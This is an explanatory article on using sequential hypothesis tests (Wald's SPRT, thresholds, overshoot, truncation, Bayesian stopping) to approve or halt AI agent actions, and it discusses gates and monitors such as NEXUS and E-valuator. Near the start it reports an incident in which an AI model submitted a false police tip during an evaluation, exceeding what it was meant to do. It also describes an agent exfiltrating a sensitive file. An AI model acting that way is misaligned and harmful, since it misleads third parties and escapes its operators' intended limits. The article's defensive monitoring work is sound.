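# Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Approving or Halting AI Agent Actions

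## What does it mean to approve or halt an agent's action by a sequential test?

A sequential hypothesis test is a statistical procedure for evaluating evidence one piece at a time. After each piece, the tester accepts a hypothesis, rejects it, or collects another piece. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the theory during the Second World War, and it is now a standard tool in quality control and clinical trials. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, where the hypothesis is that an agent's planned or ongoing action is acceptable.

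An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps instead of returning one answer. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, plans, calls a tool, reflects on the result and updates its memory. An action is a single intervention in the outside world, such as sending an email, deleting a file or running a command. The whole sequence of actions and observations on one task is a trajectory, or run. The same starting point can lead to different runs, and many failures come from how the parts work together, so the paper argues that testers have to judge runs as well as components.

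A check is any single piece of evidence about an action or a run, such as a second model's verdict, a test result, or a human reviewer's opinion. A verifier is a model or program that scores an agent's steps or outputs.

Checking an action beforehand matters most when nobody can undo it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated exercise in which it invented and performed tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip that hinted at information it did not have. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists it with several other kinds of unintended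 action and rates the real-world impact of them all as minimal. For the tip, this was partly luck, because the police site had marked it as spam.

Anthropic's instructions to the model forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report. A list of prohibitions allows any action its writer didn't think of. Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That response was too broad, because it blocks harmless page visits as well as false tips.

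### Gates that already have a middle outcome

Some gates fall between those extremes and grade the evidence. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads an agent's plan before any tool runs. The gate checks the plan against nine fixed rules, scans its details for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious addresses, and grades any violations from low to critical. A small statistical model also gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1, using nine features such as the number of steps and whether any step is irreversible. The gate then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it, or returns it for revision.

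NEXUS blocks a plan with two critical violations. If there is exactly one, it blocks the plan when the score is 0.75 or above and asks the user otherwise. It also asks the user about a high-severity violation, and it sends the plan back if the violation is medium-severity. If a plan has nothing worse than a low-severity violation, NEXUS still asks the user when the score is 0.70 or above.

The two cut-offs do not set an error rate. On 128 synthetic test plans, NEXUS allowed 6 of the 103 unsafe ones and flagged 1 of the 25 safe ones. When Hossain and colleagues varied both cut-offs across a grid of values, the share of unsafe plans caught stayed at 94.2%, because the rules caught all of those plans and the score only shifted plans between "block" and "ask". No setting in that grid would let an operator limit the share of unsafe plans allowed to 1%. The paper is also inconsistent about where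 the cut-offs came from. One passage says they were selected on 63 validation plans, while another names 0.30 and 0.10 as the best pair on those same plans.

The measured rates do not hold for other plans either. On a second set of 200 plans, which the researchers wrote to avoid the rules' vocabulary, NEXUS blocked or held up 16 of the 35 that it should have allowed.

A calibrated score still depends on the mixture of safe and unsafe plans, so calibration alone does not justify a threshold. Hossain and colleagues adjusted the score so that about three quarters of the plans scored 0.75 should be unsafe. Just over 80% of the test plans were unsafe, so on that set a calibrated score of 0.75 makes a plan slightly less likely to be unsafe than one picked at random. If only one plan in a hundred were unsafe, the same evidence would put the chance of harm below 1%. Justifying a threshold requires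 a measure of evidence that does not change with the mixture, and the threshold has to be based on the errors the operator is willing to tolerate.

### Two hypotheses, two errors and a naval captain

Here, the null hypothesis (H0) is that the action or run is acceptable, and the alternative (H1) is that it is harmful or failing. A false block, also called a false alarm or type I error, means blocking or halting something acceptable. A false approval, which many papers call a missed detection or type II error, means letting something harmful go ahead. The false block rate, alpha, is the share of acceptable actions that are blocked or halted, and the false approval rate, beta, is the share of harmful actions that are allowed, so neither rate changes merely because harmful actions become rarer.

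The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under H1 than under H0. If f₁ and f₀ give the probability of a single result under each hypothesis, and the results are independent, then after m checks with results z₁ to zₘ the ratio is

L = [f₁(z₁) × … × f₁(zₘ)] / [f₀(z₁) × … × f₀(zₘ)].

In Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's prewar theory, the tester fixes m in advance, computes L once, and rejects H0 if L is large enough. For a given m, the tester can make either error as rare as desired, but not both.

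The US Navy encountered the drawback of fixing m when it wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reprints Friedman's account. The standard advice was to fire the two designs in pairs, say 1,000 times, and to call A superior if it won more than 53% of the rounds and B superior if A won fewer than 47%. A result in between would be inconclusive. Captain Garret L. Schuyler objected that this could be wasteful, because an experienced ordnance officer watching the test might see after a few hundred rounds that the new design was worse, or much better than anyone had hoped. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, then analysts at the government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, worked on the problem but did not completely solve it, so they took it to Wald.

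Wald let the number of observations depend on their results. In his sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, the tester updates L after every observation, rejects H0 if L rises to an upper limit, and accepts H0 if L falls to a lower limit. If L is between the limits, the tester takes another observation, whereas a result in the Navy's middle range left the tester without a decision after a thousand shells. A short formula gives both of Wald's limits from alpha and beta.

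Such a test ends at a stopping time, which means that the decision to stop depends only on what the tester has seen so far. The rule "stop at the first flag" meets this condition, but "stop just before the first flag" doesn't, because the tester would have to know the next result to follow it.

NEXUS resembles Wald's test but implements only part of it. When it asks the user to confirm, the user's answer alone decides the outcome. The policy has no step that combines this answer with the earlier evidence and checks the total against an error limit.

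### An example with fixed numbers

Suppose a check on an agent's action returns either a flag or a pass. The check flags an acceptable action with probability 0.1 and a harmful one with probability 0.7. The operator will tolerate blocking at most 5% of acceptable actions and approving at most 1% of harmful ones. Assume for now that repeated checks are independent given whether the action is acceptable or harmful, which is a strong assumption when the verdicts all come from one model.

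An operator who relies on one check blocks 10% of acceptable actions and approves 30% of harmful ones, exceeding both limits. With two checks, blocking only when both flag the action lowers false blocks to 1% but raises false approvals to 51%. Blocking when either one flags it gives 19% false blocks and 9% false approvals. No rule based on the number of flags from two checks meets both limits.

The likelihood ratio starts at 1, before any evidence. A flag is seven times as probable from a harmful action as from an acceptable one (0.7/0.1), so it multiplies the ratio by 7. A pass multiplies it by 0.3/0.9, or one third. A flag followed by a pass leaves the ratio at about 2.3, which is too weak to justify a decision, and a second flag raises it to about 16. Starting from 1, three passes in a row lower it to 1/27. A pass is weaker evidence than a flag because a harmful action passes a single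 check 30% of the time, and it takes two passes to outweigh one flag. The operator sets a stricter limit on false approvals than on false halts, so the gate needs a good deal of this weaker evidence before it can approve an action.

### Holding an action and watching a run

"Continue" can mean two different things for an agent. In a gate, which tests a single action before it happens, it means that the action waits, unchanged, while evidence about it builds up. The Philadelphia form would have been a natural place for a gate because the text was complete and the model had sent nothing.

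A monitor checks a run while it is under way, so "continue" means that the agent keeps acting. In *E-valuator* (2025), for example, a verifier scores the agent's trajectory after each step, and the test uses the scores so far to predict whether the run will end in a correct output. Here H0 is the hypothesis that the run is successful, although the paper labels successful runs 1 and failing runs 0. The test can reject H0 at any step, which raises an alarm, but it accepts H0 only if the run ends without an alarm. It makes sense not to accept earlier, because a run that has looked fine for ten steps can still go wrong at the eleventh.

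For a gate, another check takes time and money. A monitor gets its next piece of evidence from the agent's next step, so waiting for it also means accepting whatever that step does. Hossain and colleagues describe a session in which an agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, then sends the contents to an outside address. Viewed alone, the last step is an ordinary network request. In sessions the researchers wrote for this test, NEXUS missed all 95 critical turns when it judged each turn separately and caught all 95 when it kept a memory of earlier turns. Sessions written for the purpose are an easy test, so the result probably overstates how well the method works. The example still shows why monitors and gates belong together. Memory of the earlier steps gives reason to suspect the last one, but only a gate in front of that step can stop the file from being sent.

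Developers also run sequential tests before release to evaluate a version of an agent rather than a single action. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to repeated trials of a version, with the outcomes pass, fail and continue testing. The null hypothesis is that the agent's success rate is at least some required level, such as 90% of trials. Continuing to test before release endangers nobody, but a version that passes can still propose a harmful action later.

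### What the third outcome requires

Holding an action is only useful if the pause itself does no harm. In some settings, this is easy to ensure. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a framework for agents that propose changes to themselves. The framework accepts a proposed update, rejects it or declares the evidence inconclusive. Under a conservative policy, the current version stays in place unless the update is accepted. Actions in the world are often harder to pause safely. A payment may have a deadline, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. An operator who treats waiting as neutral in such cases will underestimate the harm done by false blocks.

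A sequential test also needs a source of new evidence. Running a fixed rule on the same plan twice gives the same result, so the extra evidence has to come from elsewhere, often from a slower or more expensive source. On the harder set of 200 plans, Hossain and colleagues also tried the language model GPT-4o as a judge. It separated safe from unsafe plans better than NEXUS, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.956 against 0.881, but it took about 1.2 seconds per plan, while NEXUS takes a fraction of a millisecond. That suggests running NEXUS on every plan and GPT-4o only on those still in doubt.

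The operator also needs a rule for collecting the extra evidence. In the running example, someone who keeps rechecking an acceptable action and blocks it at the first flag has a 65% chance of blocking it within ten checks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore permits additional sampling only if the researchers planned it beforehand or the procedure remains valid when they look at the data repeatedly.

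*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) combines these pieces in one procedure. For each item of evidence, the policy chooses whether to query an AI, query a human, or query the AI first and then escalate to a human. Each answer updates a running likelihood ratio, which the policy compares with Wald-style limits. If the ratio is still between the limits when this main stage ends, a fallback stage makes further queries as needed and always reaches a decision. The tolerated error rates have to cover both stages, so the procedure splits alpha and beta between them. A gate for agents must likewise count errors on actions that are still unresolved when the checks run out. If it blocks those actions, the acceptable ones count towards the 5%, and if it allows them, the harmful ones count towards the 1%.

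## How do tolerated error rates become thresholds?

The operator in the running example will tolerate 5% false blocks and 1% false approvals. To apply those limits, the gate needs one threshold for the evidence that justifies a block and another for an approval. The SPRT, which Wald published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), converts the tolerated error rates into these thresholds with two short formulas.

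Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios, so the gate keeps a running sum S, which starts at 0. Each check adds the natural logarithm of its own likelihood ratio. In the example a flag adds log 7, or 1.95, and a pass adds log(1/3), which means that it subtracts 1.10. After every check the gate

- blocks the action if S ≥ log((1 − beta)/alpha),
- approves it if S ≤ log(beta/(1 − alpha)),
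- runs another check if S lies in between.

With alpha at 0.05 and beta at 0.01, the thresholds on the log-likelihood ratio are 2.99 and −4.55. The gate blocks once the results are at least 19.8 times as probable from a harmful action as from an acceptable one, and approves once they are at least 95 times as probable from an acceptable action as from a harmful one.

Two flags at the start bring S to 3.89, so the gate blocks the action. A flag, a pass and another flag bring S only to 2.79, so the gate runs a fourth check. Four passes at the start bring S to −4.39, just short of approval, and a fifth brings it to −5.49, so the gate approves the action. An action that has drawn one flag needs six passes for approval.

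TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, an online text for engineers, stresses that the thresholds depend only on the tolerated error rates. An operator who switches to a better check keeps the thresholds of 2.99 and −4.55 and changes only the amounts that flags and passes contribute. Correct thresholds therefore don't protect against incorrect amounts. If the checks flag fewer than the assumed 70% of harmful actions, the gate will approve more of those actions than the operator intended.

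### Why the formulas nearly work

U is the upper limit on the likelihood ratio, and V is the lower limit. The gate's actual false block rate is a, and its actual false approval rate is b. These may differ from the alpha and beta that the operator asked for.

Consider any sequence of results that ends in a block, such as two flags in a row. An acceptable action produces it with probability 0.01 and a harmful one with probability 0.49, which is 49 times as large. The factor of 49 is simply the likelihood ratio at the moment of stopping. The gate blocks only when that ratio is at least U, so every blocking sequence is at least U times as probable from a harmful action. Now add up the probabilities of all the blocking sequences. For harmful actions the total is 1 − b, and for acceptable ones it is a, so

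1 − b ≥ U × a.

The same argument for the approving sequences gives

b ≤ V × (1 − a).

Statisticians call this step a change of measure because it converts probabilities under one hypothesis into probabilities under the other. The step assumes that the gate always reaches a decision eventually. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that it does, because the chance of remaining undecided falls at least geometrically as the number of checks grows.

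These are Wald's inequalities, and they hold without approximation for any U and V. If the ratio always equaled one of the limits when the gate stopped, both would become equalities. Setting a = alpha and b = beta and solving for U and V would then give the formulas above, U = (1 − beta)/alpha and V = beta/(1 − alpha).

The formulas are approximations because the ratio usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing exactly on it. Substituting Wald's values of U and V into the inequalities shows that a is at most alpha/(1 − beta) and b is at most beta/(1 − alpha), which are 5.05% and 1.05% in the example. Adding the two inequalities shows that a + b cannot exceed alpha + beta, so at most one of the error rates can exceed its tolerated value.

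*Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (BenZvi, Connolly and Westerhoff, 2007), a paper on finding the sources of cosmic rays, goes further and states that the real error rates never exceed alpha and beta. This is slightly too strong. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) emphasises that Wald's thresholds do not guarantee that either rate, taken on its own, stays within its limit, although at least two software packages use them unchanged.

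If the thresholds are set to U = 1/alpha and V = beta, Wald's inequalities guarantee that both error rates stay within their tolerated limits. In the example, this moves the upper threshold from 19.8 to 20 and the lower one from 1/95 to 1/100. No sequence of forty or fewer flags and passes produces a likelihood ratio between the old and new thresholds, so the gate makes the same decisions as before, with no extra checks. When a single check provides very fine-grained evidence, the stricter thresholds can require slightly more checks.

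### Overshoot

Because a check in the example has only two outcomes, the operator can calculate the real error rates exactly. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021) do this kind of calculation for a range of tests on yes/no data in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*. After each check, the operator lists the numbers of flags an undecided action could have, with the probability of each. The next check splits every entry into two, one for a flag and one for a pass, and any entry that crosses a threshold leaves the list. In the example, the list never has more than three entries.

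| Checks so far | Acceptable actions blocked | Harmful actions approved | Acceptable actions undecided | Harmful actions undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0% | 99% | 51% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 39% | 15% |
| 7 | 1.7% | 0.5% | 13% | 9% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 4% | 2% |
| No cap | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

The operator asked for error rates of 5% and 1% but gets 1.9% and 0.6% because of overshoot, the amount by which the evidence passes a threshold. For example, two flags bring the ratio to 49 when 19.8 would have been enough. When the gate blocks an acceptable action, the ratio at stopping averages about 52. Replacing U with this average turns Wald's first inequality into an equality, which gives an error rate of 0.994/52, or 1.9%. When the gate approves an acceptable action, the ratio averages about 1/168, although 1/95 would have been enough.

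The size of a single step limits the overshoot. One check can multiply the ratio by at most 7 or divide it by at most 3. *The sequential probability ratio test* includes an exercise whose result implies that, with these limits, the false block rate must be at least 0.7% and the false approval rate at least 0.3%. More informative checks mean larger steps and usually more overshoot. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests in which a decision took only 1.6 observations on average. The targets were 5% and 10%, and the simulated error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%.

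Wald knew his thresholds were approximate but did not think it mattered much. In a passage QuantEcon quotes, he argues that their only real disadvantage is that the test may need more observations. For a gate, more observations mean more checks while an action waits, so it is worth seeing whether the operator can avoid any of them.

The operator can block sooner and stay within both error limits. If U is lowered from 19.8 to 16, the sequence flag, pass, flag becomes enough for a block. The false block rate rises to 3.3%, still under the 5% limit, the false approval rate stays at about 0.6%, and no sequence takes longer than before. Approving sooner, however, would push the false approval rate over its 1% limit. Approving after four straight passes would let through 0.81% of harmful actions, and harmful actions that draw one flag and six passes would bring the total above 1%.

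Each yes/no check shifts the evidence by one of two fixed amounts, so only certain error rates are possible. In a symmetrical example from Novikov and colleagues, which tests a success rate of 45% against one of 55%, an SPRT with equal error rates can have rates of 9.9%, 8.3% or 6.9%, but nothing in between.

Exact thresholds are harder to calculate when a verifier returns a continuous score or the evidence has a complicated distribution. For these cases, Fischer and Ramdas propose a method called boosting. Any excess over the threshold is useless, so they can inflate each observation's likelihood ratio without breaking the error guarantee, and they calculate by how much before seeing the observation. In simulations with normally distributed data and only an upper threshold, boosting reduced the number of observations by 3.4% to 11.8%. They recommend the ordinary SPRT whenever it is possible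 to calculate its exact thresholds, which takes only a spreadsheet for yes/no checks.

### What is optimal about the test

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low as those of a given SPRT needs fewer observations on average under either H0 or H1. *The sequential probability ratio test* calls this result unexpectedly strong, since one might expect that a test could use fewer observations on harmful actions if it used more on acceptable ones.

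The theorem compares tests by their actual error rates, not the rates the operator requested. The gate with Wald's thresholds therefore needs the fewest observations on average to achieve error rates of 1.9% and 0.6%, but the operator didn't request those rates. The version with U = 16 also satisfies the operator's limits and stops sooner on some actions. TU Berlin attributes the optimality to Wald's thresholds for the requested rates, which is correct only if there is no overshoot.

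The theorem also has two conditions that agents will often violate. One is that the checks are independent and identically distributed, given whether the action is acceptable or harmful. A gate that runs a fixed rule, then a language model, then a person uses three kinds of check with different error rates. Wald's inequalities still hold in this case, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that they don't require independence either. But they do require the correct likelihood ratio for all the results together. If the checks tend to repeat each other's mistakes and the operator still adds 1.95 for every flag, S is no longer the logarithm of that ratio. TU Berlin warns that the real error rates can then be orders of magnitude above the targets.

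The other condition is that there are exactly two fully specified possibilities. In the example, checks flag one kind of action 10% of the time and the other kind 70% of the time, but real actions do not fall neatly into two kinds.

### Actions of middling risk

Suppose an agent wants to email a customer list to a contractor who probably has permission to see it, and each check flags this action with probability 0.36. Flags then add 0.36 × 1.95 = 0.70 per check on average, and passes subtract 0.64 × 1.10 = 0.70. These cancel, so the sum crosses a threshold only through random variation. The gate blocks about 56% of such actions after an average of nine checks, more than it needs for either an acceptable or a harmful action.

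Stricter error limits can make the SPRT slower on average than a test of fixed size when the true rate lies between the two rates being tested. Novikov and colleagues calculated the number of observations needed to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 20% when the true rate is about 14%. With both error limits at 5%, the SPRT takes 107 observations on average and the fixed test takes 135. With both limits at 0.1%, the SPRT averages 583 and the fixed test takes 479. At those stricter limits, one SPRT run in a hundred takes at least 2,280. An operator who looks only at averages for clearly good and clearly bad actions would not anticipate these delays.

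Statisticians deal with the middle by using composite hypotheses, which each cover a range of rates. For the gate, H0 could be that checks flag the action at most 10% of the time, and H1 that they flag it at least 70% of the time. The gate can keep using the amounts and thresholds for 10% and 70%. Changing a flag into a pass never raises S, so an action flagged less than 10% of the time is no more likely to be blocked than one flagged exactly 10% of the time. By the same reasoning, an action flagged more than 70% of the time is no more likely to be approved than one flagged exactly 70% of the time. Fischer and Ramdas prove the corresponding result for their boosted test, provided stronger observations always favour the higher rate.

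The gap from 10% to 70% is called the indifference zone because the operator is assumed not to mind which way the gate decides there. That assumption would be hard to defend in this example. If checks flag an action half the time, the gate approves it about 11% of the time, eleven times the limit for harmful actions. The operator can narrow the zone by lowering its upper edge to 50%. A flag then adds 1.61 and a pass subtracts only 0.59, so approval takes eight straight passes instead of five. The operator can't close the zone completely and keep low error rates on both sides, because actions just above and just below a single cut-off produce almost identical evidence.

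The optimality theorem does not cover true rates inside the zone, so in the 1950s Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss looked for the test that minimizes the largest average number of observations across all true rates. Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes Gary Lorden's approximate solution, which runs two one-sided tests at once. Each compares one end of the zone with a point inside it, and the procedure stops when either test rejects its end. Novikov and colleagues calculated exact solutions for yes/no data. When they tested 10% against 20% with both error limits at 0.1%, the optimal test averaged 364 observations at the worst rate, and 99% of its runs finished within 592. It gives up some speed at the two ends of the zone, which seems a reasonable trade for a gate that handles many ambiguous actions.

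*The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (Fauss, Poor and Zoubir, 2026) studies a stricter requirement, that the average number of observations stay below a limit whatever the evidence looks like, even if it matches neither hypothesis nor anything in between. If the stopping rule involves no randomness, that limit becomes a hard cap, and the best test always uses every observation up to the cap, which removes the benefit of early stopping. A test can do better by stopping some runs at random and using the saved observations in others. Random stopping may be acceptable in a radio receiver, but an operator would struggle to explain to a user why the check on their payment was cut short at random.

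### When the checks run out

Every real gate has a deadline, so it must do something with actions that are still undecided when the checks run out. Ending a test at such a limit is called truncation. Suppose the gate in the example can run at most ten checks per action. After ten checks, it has blocked 1.8% of acceptable actions and approved 0.6% of harmful ones. Another 4.4% of acceptable actions and 2.4% of harmful ones are still undecided, each with three or four flags.

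| Rule for undecided actions after ten checks | False blocks | False approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Block them all | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Approve them all | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Block if the likelihood ratio is above 1, otherwise approve | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Escalate to a person | 1.8% plus the person's false blocks | 0.6% plus the person's false approvals |

None of the three automatic rules meets both limits. Blocking every action still undecided exceeds the 5% limit on false blocks, and approving them all produces false approvals at three times the permitted rate. Following the likelihood ratio comes closest. With an eleventh check it would meet both limits, with 2.8% false blocks and 0.7% false approvals.

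TU Berlin recommends allowing for the extra error, but says it is usually negligible if the cap is at least twice the average number of observations needed under H1. In the example, a harmful action needs about four checks on average, so a cap of ten satisfies that rule, but the gate still exceeds its 1% limit. The operator should therefore calculate the effect for the actual cap.

BenZvi and colleagues, following Wald, give an upper bound on the error rates for cases where exact calculation is too difficult. If the likelihood ratio decides the outcome when the test reaches its cap, the false block rate is at most alpha plus the chance that an acceptable action reaches the cap undecided with a ratio above 1. A matching bound holds for false approvals. In their example, with both error limits at 0.1%, the cap had to be about 180 observations before the added terms became practically zero,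 whatever gap they set between the chance rate and the weakest signal.

Escalation adds the reviewer's errors to the gate's own. To stay within the 1% limit, the reviewer can approve at most 18% of the harmful actions that arrive undecided. The 5% limit leaves more room, allowing the reviewer to block up to 73% of the acceptable ones. These error rates apply to hard cases that ten checks have failed to settle, so a reviewer's record on ordinary actions may overstate their accuracy here. If one action in a hundred is harmful, the reviewer also sees about 180 acceptable actions for every harmful one, which makes the job harder because people who almost always approve tend to stop looking carefully.

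A monitor such as *E-valuator* has no lower threshold at which to accept a run early. Fischer and Ramdas show that an upper threshold of 1/alpha (20 in the example) still keeps the false halt rate within alpha, however long the run lasts. But the false approval rate depends on how much evidence arrives before the run ends. It could be high for a short run, and the monitor has no beta setting to prevent that.

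### What the operator still has to choose

In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald lets the investigator decide which risks of a wrong decision are tolerable. Each risk is defined at a particular value of the quantity being tested, which the investigator must also choose. The operator of a gate therefore makes four choices: alpha, beta and the two ends of the indifference zone. An operator who can assign a numerical loss to each mistake and each check can derive the thresholds from those losses instead, but someone then has to defend the losses chosen.

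Making the tolerated error rates much stricter moves the thresholds only modestly. Cutting false approvals from 1% to 0.1% lowers the approval threshold from −4.55 to −6.86, so the gate needs seven straight passes instead of five. Cutting false blocks from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of straight flags needed to block from two to three. Very small error rates are tempting because they require so few extra observations, but they can be trusted only if the sixth and seventh passes are as informative as the first.

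Alpha is also easy to misread as the chance that a blocked action was acceptable. If one action in a hundred is harmful, about two thirds of the actions the example gate blocks are acceptable, even though it blocks only 1.9% of acceptable actions. BenZvi and colleagues discuss an alternative that compares the probabilities of the hypotheses themselves. The result is more intuitive, but it depends on how common harmful and acceptable actions are, as does the calibrated score in NEXUS. An operator may have little basis for estimating those rates when an agent has new tools or new users.

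The definition of harm matters more than any of these numbers because it affects the 0.7 figure itself. To estimate that figure, someone collects actions, labels some of them harmful and measures how often the checks flag those. The person labelling has to decide whether to count cases such as a false police tip that ends up in a spam folder. If they include only blatant cases, such as deleting a company's database, the checks might flag 90% of them. Each pass would then subtract 2.20, and the gate would approve after three passes in a row. Subtler harmful actions, which the same checks flag only 70% of the time, would get three straight passes 2.7% of the time. Those approvals alone would put the gate over its 1% limit for the subtler actions, even with every formula applied correctly.

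## How many checks are needed, and when is another worth its price?

The gate stops when the total evidence reaches either threshold, 2.99 or −4.55. The number of checks this takes depends on how much evidence each check contributes, and Wald found a simple way to calculate the average.

### The average number of checks

Let N be the number of checks the gate runs on an action and S the total evidence when it stops. Wald's identity is

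average S = (average N) × (average evidence per check).

This identity needs a proof because the results also determine when the gate stops. If it stops after exactly two checks, for example, both must have been flags, so in those cases the evidence per check is 1.95 even for acceptable actions. *The sequential probability ratio test* handles this by taking the checks one at a time. Whether the gate runs a fifth check depends only on the first four results, so the fifth result is as likely to be a flag as any other. Its average contribution to S is therefore the average evidence per check multiplied by the probability that the gate runs a fifth check. Adding up these contributions for every possible check gives the identity. The proof requires checks that are independent and alike, a finite average N, and a stopping time, meaning that the decision to stop uses only the results so far. The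 identity fails for the rule "stop just before the first flag", because every check that counted would be a pass.

The average evidence per check is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a harmful action, it is 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.3 × 1.10 = 1.03 toward blocking. For an acceptable action, it is 0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.79 toward approving. The two differ because KL divergence is not symmetric.

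If the gate always stopped exactly on a threshold and made errors at the rates the operator tolerates, an acceptable action would end at −4.55 in 95% of cases and at 2.99 in the other 5%, which averages −4.18. Dividing 4.18 by 0.79 gives an average of 5.3 checks. The same calculation for a harmful action gives 2.91/1.03, or 2.8 checks.

The exact averages, from the same step-by-step calculation as the error rates, are 6.3 and 3.9 checks. The identity is exact, so the whole difference comes from overshoot. Acceptable actions actually end at about −5.03 on average, and 5.03/0.79 is about 6.3.

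The lower figures are still useful because they are minimums. A verdict based on check results can't separate acceptable actions from harmful ones better than the results themselves do. A verdict that blocks 5% of acceptable actions and 99% of harmful ones carries an average of 4.18 units of evidence about an acceptable action, so the checks must supply at least that much. No stopping rule that uses these checks and meets both limits can average fewer than 5.3 checks on acceptable actions. A better rule could therefore save only about one check per action, and an operator who wants to save more needs better checks.

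A fixed-size test needs 11 checks to meet the same limits, and it blocks the action if at least four flag it. Tests with eight, nine or ten checks narrowly miss those limits. With ten checks and the same cut-off, for instance, the test approves 1.06% of harmful actions. The sequential gate therefore uses 43% fewer checks than the 11-check test on acceptable actions and 65% fewer on harmful ones.

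The saving can be larger. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a system that repeatedly asks language models a yes/no question. They prove that the best fixed plan needs four times as many queries as the best sequential plan needs on average, when each answer is only slightly better than a coin flip and the tolerated error is very small. A fixed plan must include enough queries to withstand an unlucky series of answers, and the system runs all of them every time. The saving in the example is less than a factor of four because its checks are informative and its error limits are moderate.

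### Strict limits are cheap and weak checks are expensive

The thresholds change with the logarithm of the error limits, so making a limit ten times stricter adds a fixed number of checks. Cutting false approvals from 1% to 0.1% adds about 2.8 checks to the average acceptable action and almost none to the average harmful one. Cutting false blocks tenfold adds about 2.2 checks to the average harmful action. In most deployments, nearly all actions are acceptable, so a stricter limit on false approvals adds checks to most of the traffic.

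A weaker check must be run far more times to reach a decision. The table applies Wald's approximation to three checks whose flag rates all centre on 40%, with the error limits unchanged.

| Acceptable actions flagged | Harmful actions flagged | Checks per acceptable action | Checks per harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 55% | 22 | 14 |
| 32.5% | 47.5% | 90 | 60 |

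The number of checks needed roughly quadruples each time the gap between the flag rates halves. With a smaller gap, each flag or pass is weaker evidence, and misleading results cancel more of the correct ones. In QuantEcon's simulations, tests also took longer when the two distributions were closer together.

An operator who wants faster decisions should therefore improve the check before relaxing the limits. Replacing the check in the second row of the table with the better one in the first saves 17 checks per acceptable action, while raising the tolerated false approval rate from 1% to 10% would save fewer than three.

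### When to stop paying for evidence

Nothing so far takes the price of a check into account. If each check costs a fraction of a cent and a false approval could wipe a customer's database, six checks may be too few. Optimal stopping theory deals with this by measuring every consequence on a single scale.

Suppose that 2% of the actions reaching the gate are harmful, and that each check carries a loss of 1, a false approval a loss of 1,000, and a false block a loss of 20. Without any checks, approving an action has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.98 × 20 = 19.6. The gate should therefore block the action if it has to decide immediately, even though 98% of actions are harmless.

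Now suppose it runs one check first. The check returns a flag 11.2% of the time, which raises the probability of harm to 12.5%. Blocking is then the better decision, with an expected loss of 17.5. The rest of the time the check returns a pass, which lowers the probability of harm to 0.68%, and approving then has an expected loss of 6.76. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives 7.96, and the check itself adds 1. The total of 8.96 is less than half of the 19.6 expected without a check, so the check is well worth running.

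The gate can reconsider after each result, so the value of one check includes the option of buying others. If π is the current probability of harm and J(π) is the lowest expected cost from that point on, then

J(π) = min{1,000π, 20(1 − π), 1 + E[J(π′)]}.

The three terms are the costs of approving, blocking and running another check, and π′ is the probability of harm after the next result. This is a Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed the general method in the 1950s. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) had already described the best rule for a wide class of such problems and solved the case of two actions and a constant cost per observation. It used backward induction, which QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* says anticipated Bellman's methods.

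The best rule has two thresholds, as Wald's test does, but they apply to the probability of harm, π. Any fixed plan for checking and deciding has an expected loss that is a straight line in π, because it is an average of the plan's losses for harmful and for acceptable actions. J is the lowest of these lines at each point, so its graph bends downwards. Therefore, if immediate approval is best at two values of π, it is also best everywhere between them. The same holds for blocking, so the gate should approve over one unbroken range starting at 0 and block over another ending at 1. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, proved in considerable generality that such ranges are unbroken, or convex.

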